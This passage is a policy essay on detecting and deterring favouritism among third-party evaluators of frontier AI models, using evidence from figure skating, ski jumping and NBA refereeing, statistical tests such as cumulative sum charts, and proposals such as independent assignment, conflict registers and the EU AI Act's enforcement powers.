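How sure the auditor needs to be depends on what will be done to the evaluator. If leaving a captured evaluator in place does ten times as much harm as reassigning an innocent one, reassignment is worthwhile when the probability of capture is above 1/11, or 9%. If punishing an innocent evaluator is ten times as bad as letting a captured one go unpunished, the auditor should wait until the probability exceeds 10/11, or 91%. In the earlier example, the probability of capture after one flag was 46%, which justifies reassignment but not punishment.

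When a test flags an evaluator, the auditor should first recheck the record, which takes little effort and accuses nobody. The auditor should look for a wrong model version, a missing protocol or a mistaken entry in the register of connections, then repeat the test on new scores. Basic facts can be wrong even in a murder case. When statisticians re-examined the de Berk data, they found that two incidents had fallen outside her shifts and that they could not place several others.

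If the gap survives, the auditor should show the evaluator the items behind it and ask for an explanation. A useful explanation makes a prediction, which the auditor should check on cases the evaluator has not yet seen. For example, an evaluator who says a developer's safeguards block an apparent danger should be able to point to the safeguard, and one who claims special expertise should show the same pattern with unconnected developers' models. Developers and rival evaluators may also want to contest a score. The International Skating Union is considering whether to let skaters challenge judges' marks, according to Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026).

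Reassignment can begin while these checks continue, particularly if a developer is about to release a model based on the disputed report. A second, unconnected evaluator can repeat the critical tests, and the first can assess developers it has no connection to. Under the ISU's disciplinary procedures (ISU (2025)), warnings, demotions and appointments are technical decisions, separate from discipline, because nobody has a right to a particular post. Evaluators should likewise know in advance that reassignment is not a finding of guilt.

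The reassignment has to cover every role in which the evaluator could do harm. Hersh's *In (sort of) suspending a skating judge, international federation mocks fans* reports that Huang, while suspended as a judge, could still serve as a technical controller, who oversees the identification of jumps and spins. The equivalent would be an AI evaluator who is barred from grading a developer's models but still chooses the test items.

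A persistent gap with no good explanation justifies looking into payments, job offers and messages. In sumo, phone messages finally proved match-fixing years after the statistics had pointed to it. An auditor will usually need a contract or a legal order to see such records, so evaluators should agree to give access before they are hired. The investigators should also be independent of the developer. When USA Fencing looked into suspicious refereeing, it brought in outside firms, including an economics consultancy. They reviewed the evidence, conducted interviews and found no sign of a wider problem among referees at national tournaments.

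Sanctions should come last and match what the evidence proves. Repeated, unexplained favouritism can justify ending an evaluator's appointment, but an accusation of bribery needs evidence of a payment. The ISU's procedures again offer a starting point. The three panel members must have had no earlier involvement in the case and cannot share the accused's nationality. The accused can reply in writing and appeal to an outside court, and the ISU publishes final decisions in full. Penalties range from a warning to exclusion for life. Suspended officials can return, and ISU's *Junior Pairs* lists Huang as referee and Chen as a judge at the same 2025–26 event.

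Punishing the evaluator does not correct the safety verdict. If a developer released a model because of a biased report, someone has to test that model again, even if the auditor never finds out whether the bias was deliberate.

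## Keeping detection effective once evaluators know about it

Evaluators who know an auditor is studying their scores may stop favouring connected developers or find ways to favour them that the auditor's tests miss. Figure skating offers evidence on both, because the International Skating Union (ISU) hid judges' marks from outsiders and later revealed them again.

### Fourteen years of anonymous marks

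After the 2002 Olympic scandal, the ISU stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark. It argued that this would make vote trading harder, because people have little reason to trade for a vote they cannot check. A judge under pressure from a national federation could promise to help and then mark honestly. The ISU also began discarding some judges' marks at random, for example three out of 12. A bloc would then need eight members to be sure of a majority of the nine remaining marks, compared with seven if all 12 counted.

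Opponents replied that anonymity also hid bias from everyone outside the ISU. The US federation agreed and kept naming judges at its national competitions. Random discarding also affected the results of the 2006 World Championships, where the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if every mark had counted.

Zitzewitz notes that university departments have the same argument about secret ballots. Open voting may restrain personal bias, but it may also lead junior staff to copy the senior colleagues who control their careers. Which effect is larger can't be determined from theory, so he compared skating results from before the scandal with 3,678 performances from 2002 to 2004, when marks were anonymous but judges still used the old scale.

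The benefit of having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20%. It should have fallen slightly even without the reform, because the average panel grew from 8.4 to 11.1 judges, which gave each judge less influence.

The rise was not statistically significant, and the data are too noisy to conclude much. Before the scandal, the estimated benefit was 0.053 points (standard error 0.043), so a 20% rise is about 0.01 points. Even if the later estimate were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −0.07 to 0.09, so anonymity could have eliminated the benefit or more than doubled it. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, took the rise as a sign that transparency is the better approach in this case, but it is safer to say that there is no evidence that anonymity helped.

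Anonymity made auditing harder. Outsiders could no longer tell a judge's favouritism towards a compatriot from vote trading by the other judges. The ISU also altered some older score sheets online to hide judges' countries and which judge had given which mark. In 2010 it began shuffling the columns of marks, which made it harder to work out how randomly discarding some judges' marks had affected a result. Zitzewitz could study the earlier period only because he had already collected the data. Auditors of AI evaluators should likewise keep dated copies of published results.

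### Named marks return

In 2016 the national federations voted almost unanimously to end judges' anonymity, and from the 2016–17 season judges' names again appeared beside their marks. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* compared each judge's score with the average of the rest of the panel. Across more than 1,600 performances, judges gave compatriots an average advantage of 3.4 points.

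The journalists named 27 judges whose preference for compatriots had a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of arising randomly. At that cut-off, the expected number of false alarms among 200 honest judges is 0.002, so chance cannot explain the list, though shared taste or familiarity with a compatriot's routine could. Sixteen of the 27 were among the 48 judges selected for the 2018 Olympics.

We cannot tell from these results whether ending anonymity reduced bias, because there are no named marks from the anonymous years to compare them with. The 3.4 points are also for a single judge, while Zitzewitz's estimate of 0.61 is for the whole panel. On a panel of nine, one judge who adds 3.4 points raises a plain average by less than 0.4.

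Publishing judges' names with their marks made it possible to hold individual judges to account. The International Skating Union could not have publicly justified its 2018 suspensions without named marks, and critics of the 2026 ice dance result also relied on them.

In June 2026 the ISU announced that it would also use the marks to choose judges. According to ISU (2026), a system developed with the company Maelstrom has analysed three seasons of marks, from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges, for accuracy, consistency and fairness. The ISU will use the resulting rankings to appoint judges for the World Championships from the 2026–27 season, and for other major events later. A new Head of Officials will oversee both evaluation and appointments (ISU, 2026). *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (ISU, 2026) adds that computer-vision tools will support judges and may eventually become part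 of the scoring.

About 15 to 20 of the 51 judges at the 2026 Olympics showed significant bias towards compatriots, according to a forum user's notes on the Maelstrom presentation (cocteautwin, 2026, in *ISU Congress 2026*). That is roughly a third, as in 2018, but the two analyses probably used different methods, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the trend.

### Who chooses the evaluators

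Under the system Zitzewitz studied, the organiser of a skating event chose which countries would supply judges, and each country's federation picked the judge, so a federation could replace one whose marks it disliked. The ISU discussed picking the judges itself after 2002 but apparently did not.

As discussed earlier, skating federations sent their more biased judges to major events, while ski jumping's central body picked the less biased. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping judges were less biased at lesser competitions than at major ones, apparently because they wanted to be chosen for the Olympics. Skating judges were more biased at lesser competitions, possibly to please their federations.

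A developer that chooses its own evaluators can distort results even if no evaluator changes behaviour. Suppose that 20 evaluators' leanings towards a developer average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Three evaluators chosen by lottery would have a leaning of zero on average. If the developer knows their leanings and picks the three most favourable, those three will lean towards it by about 5.9 points on average. If it can only estimate their leanings from past reports, with a correlation of 0.7 between estimated and true leanings, its three picks will still lean towards it by about 4.1 points on average.

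Developers usually choose their evaluators, either by hiring them or by deciding which ones get access. Developers do not appoint government institutes, but these institutes may still need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

A central body could instead assign evaluators, using favouritism estimates from their past work. The ski jumping results suggest that this would discourage bias in routine assessments, but also that an evaluator might behave well on minor assignments to win an important one. The body would therefore have to keep checking evaluators after appointing them, particularly when a verdict could delay a major release.

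### Bias that stays within the limits

The ISU's software compares each mark with the panel's average and flags those outside a permitted range, known as the corridor. According to the ISU, a commission then reviews the flagged marks, and unjustified or repeated anomalies can lead to a sanction. BuzzFeed News rebuilt the software from public documents in 2018, and its version flagged barely 1% of marks for technical elements and even fewer for artistic components. Former officials said judges knew how to stay inside the corridor.

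Besides using a wide corridor, the software checked one performance at a time, so it could not detect a judge who gave compatriots a small advantage at every event. Suppose a judge adds half a standard deviation to every compatriot's mark, and the software flags marks more than two standard deviations from the expected value. It will flag 7.3% of this judge's marks for compatriots, compared with 4.6% for an honest judge. Over 38 marks, that is about three flags instead of two, a difference nobody would notice.

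Quality-control engineers use a *cumulative sum chart* to detect small, steady errors of this kind. If *r* is the latest residual in standard deviations, the auditor updates a running total after each mark:

new total = max(0, old total + *r* − 0.5)

The auditor investigates when the total passes 5. Subtracting 0.5 each time stops an honest evaluator's total from drifting upwards. The total never falls below zero, so years of strict marking cannot offset a later generous report. If errors are independent and normally distributed, an honest evaluator will trigger a false alarm about once in 940 marks, while an evaluator with a steady bias of 0.5 will trigger an alarm after 38 marks on average.

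A judge can also spread a bonus over many parts of the same performance, marking each jump, spin and artistic component slightly generously so that no mark stands out. Adding up the parts has limited value because a judge who honestly likes a performance also tends to mark all of it generously. Zitzewitz found that judges' marks for different parts of a performance rise and fall together. The auditor has to add up the bias across performances instead.

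Similarly, an AI evaluator could give a developer the benefit of the doubt on 200 transcripts without making an indefensible decision on any of them. Each *r* in the running total should come from a whole report, because errors on the same model are not independent. Each evaluator writes so few reports that collecting 38 could take many years. A chart for one evaluator would therefore work best on frequent, routine assessments. For rarer assessments, an auditor would have to pool reports from evaluators with similar connections.

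Some evaluators who know that an auditor examines only grades may show favouritism in other ways, such as choosing easier test items, giving the model poor tools or leaving an awkward result out of the summary. Random checks should therefore cover how evaluators chose and ran the tests, as well as how they graded the answers.

### Pressure to agree with the panel

A monitor that penalises unusual scores gives evaluators a reason to copy one another. In 2011 a video appeared to show an Italian skating judge copying colleagues' marks. Copying would have kept that judge's marks inside the corridor.

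Copying can make a panel look more accurate while making its verdict worse. Suppose five evaluators each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points. Their average has a standard error of 8/√5, or about 3.6 points. Now suppose that one of them publishes first, and each of the others moves halfway from its own estimate towards the published score. The first evaluator's error then has a weight of 0.6 in the average, and each of the others has a weight of 0.1. The standard error becomes

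8 × √(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) ≈ 5.1 points

The panel of five is now equivalent to only 2.5 independent evaluators. An auditor who measured quality by agreement would record an improvement, because the four who copied disagree with one another half as much as before.

Evaluators should submit their scores before seeing anyone else's. The auditor should choose which items to check only after the scores are in. Otherwise, evaluators could score honestly only on the items they know will be checked.

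Agreement is an even worse guide when judges collude. One judge told BuzzFeed News that five or six members of a panel sometimes settle their marks in advance, so a colleague who refuses to join in looks biased. According to cocteautwin's notes, the ISU's new system will include feedback from outside experts because the judge who disagrees with the panel is sometimes right.

An AI evaluator may likewise be the only one to find a dangerous behaviour. The favouritism regression partly protects such an evaluator, because it compares their scores for connected and unconnected developers and does not penalise strictness towards everyone. But an evaluator who discovers a real flaw in one developer's models will still look hostile to that developer. If another team can reproduce the flaw, the auditor should correct the standard used to judge evaluators and count the discovery in the evaluator's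 favour.

### Publicity and racial bias in basketball

Monitoring can also work as intended. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2010) studied fouls in the National Basketball Association (NBA), where three referees oversee each game. Price and Wolfers tested whether the difference between black and white players' foul rates changed with the number of white referees. This comparison accounts for players who commit more fouls no matter who referees, and for referees who call more fouls on everyone. Players had up to 4% fewer fouls called against them when the referees were of their own race.

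The New York Times reported the finding in May 2007, and the NBA disputed it. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Pope, Price and Wolfers repeated the analysis on later games. The bias was still there in the seasons between the end of the original data and the news coverage, but it disappeared afterwards. Its persistence in those seasons makes it less likely that the bias was already gradually declining or that the original result was a fluke.

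The league told the researchers that it had not changed referees' training or incentives in response to the study, so the researchers concluded that referees had probably corrected themselves after learning of the bias. But in July 2007, two months after the coverage, news broke that the FBI was investigating the referee Tim Donaghy over betting, and the NBA came under pressure to supervise all its referees more closely. Tighter supervision might have reduced racial bias too.

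Publicity has not had such a clear effect in skating. Eight years after BuzzFeed News named judges, Akabas still found that Olympic judges generally favoured compatriots. This may be because skating judges have more to gain from bias than referees do. A judge who favours a compatriot may please the federation that controls future appointments, whereas a referee who makes a racially biased call in a fast game probably does so unintentionally and gains nothing.

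It is therefore worth telling AI evaluators privately about small biases before taking any other action. An evaluator who has unconsciously given a friendly developer the benefit of the doubt may stop, but one whose income depends on the developer still has a reason to continue. Feedback therefore cannot replace changes to who chooses and pays evaluators.

### What auditable evaluation requires

Most of the tests that an auditor might run depend on decisions that someone has to make before the evaluation starts. Five arrangements would make the biggest difference:

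- **Item-level scores with evaluator identities.** Evaluators should store every score alongside a code for whoever gave it, including scores from before any discussion and from tests that the developer chose not to publish.
- **A register of financial ties.** The auditor should be able to check what evaluators declare against contracts and accounts.
- **Assignment and payment outside the developer's control.** The developer can supply the money, as long as it cannot choose the evaluator or withhold the fee after a harsh report.
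- **Routine overlap.** A second evaluator should grade part of every assessment, whether or not anyone suspects the first.
- **An auditor with access to confidential results.** Otherwise the auditor can examine only what developers and evaluators agree to publish.

Routine overlap can be small. Suppose an evaluator grades 500 transcripts from each of ten models built by a connected developer, and a second evaluator re-grades a random 50 from each. This adds 10% to the grading. By the earlier calculation, an auditor who already knows both evaluators' usual leniency can then reliably detect a bias of 0.33 standard deviations.

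The skating reform went from publicly showing which judge gave each mark to hiding this from everyone outside the ISU. AI evaluation could take a middle course, using codes that hide evaluators' identities from the developer and from one another but not from the auditor. A developer could not then verify that a particular grader had kept a promise, but the auditor could still look for favouritism. This would work best for individual graders within a large team. In a small field, a developer may recognise an evaluator from its methods or the questions it asks.

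This kind of anonymity gives the auditor a lot of power, so the auditor should have to publish how many evaluators it tested, how many it flagged and what happened to those it flagged. The ISU did not release its minor sanctions, and after the 2014–15 season it stopped publishing even the number of assessments (formal criticisms of judges) it issued, so outsiders could not tell whether it was enforcing its rules.

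### Proposals and laws in late 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed several of these arrangements for frontier AI companies: public registers of conflicts of interest, fees that do not depend on findings, limits on selling other services to the same client, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings, which is another argument for naming evaluators.

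They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies. It could set standards, inspect audits and revoke accreditation. It would also be well suited to do the statistical work, since it could collect scores from every evaluator and require their assessments to overlap.

Payment is the hardest part of the plan. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator whose only clients are five frontier developers must get at least 20% of its fees from one of them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to avoid direct dependence.

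One option is a pooled fund, like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay into it, and a separate body would assign evaluators and pay them a flat fee. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that provides 40% of the money could threaten every evaluator's income by leaving. A compulsory levy, fixed several years in advance, would remove most of that threat. A pool also makes evaluators depend on the body that runs it, so that body needs its own entry in the register.

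The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a way to get evaluations from someone the developer did not choose. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The accompanying voluntary code of practice also asks developers to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The developer normally chooses these evaluators. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access.

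Some of the most specific requirements in the United States come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing a new frontier model's catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to involve any. Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly audits, although developers hire the auditors themselves. These requirements will add to the public record, but neither California's law nor the European code requires two evaluators to score the same items, so an auditor would still have to arrange for that.

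### Cost, secrecy and too few experts

Independent assignment and repeated testing cost money. In Gujarat, the flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the back-checks cost extra. Re-grading stored transcripts is cheaper than attacking a model again, which takes skilled people and computing time. An auditor with a small budget could re-grade some transcripts from every report and repeat the attacks only for a random sample of reports, plus any that could determine whether a developer releases a dangerous model.

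Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. A full record of successful attacks would be useful to criminals, and scores for unreleased models could help competitors. However, the favouritism regression needs only five facts about each judgement: who gave the score, which item it concerned, whose model it was, whether the evaluator was connected to the developer, and what the score was. The auditor can run it on coded records without reading any prompts or answers, and ask for the text only if a gap needs explaining.

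For that second stage, Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, supervised work at the developer's offices and secure computing environments, which would also stop a developer from watching the tests and preparing its models for them. One system that protects both sides' secrets has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

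The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other experts contribute if they disclose theirs. Recent employees could work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This keeps expertise available, but if every team includes a connected expert, the auditor has no unconnected teams for comparison. Some teams should therefore have no connected members, even if they work more slowly.

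A developer could use the monitoring system against its critics by challenging every harsh report and accepting every generous one, so that strict evaluators spend their time defending themselves. The auditor can prevent some of this by choosing reports for review at random and examining unusually generous scores as closely as unusually harsh ones. Evaluators also need to keep their fee and access during a dispute. Otherwise, a developer could punish an evaluator simply by making an accusation, even if the auditor later rejected it.
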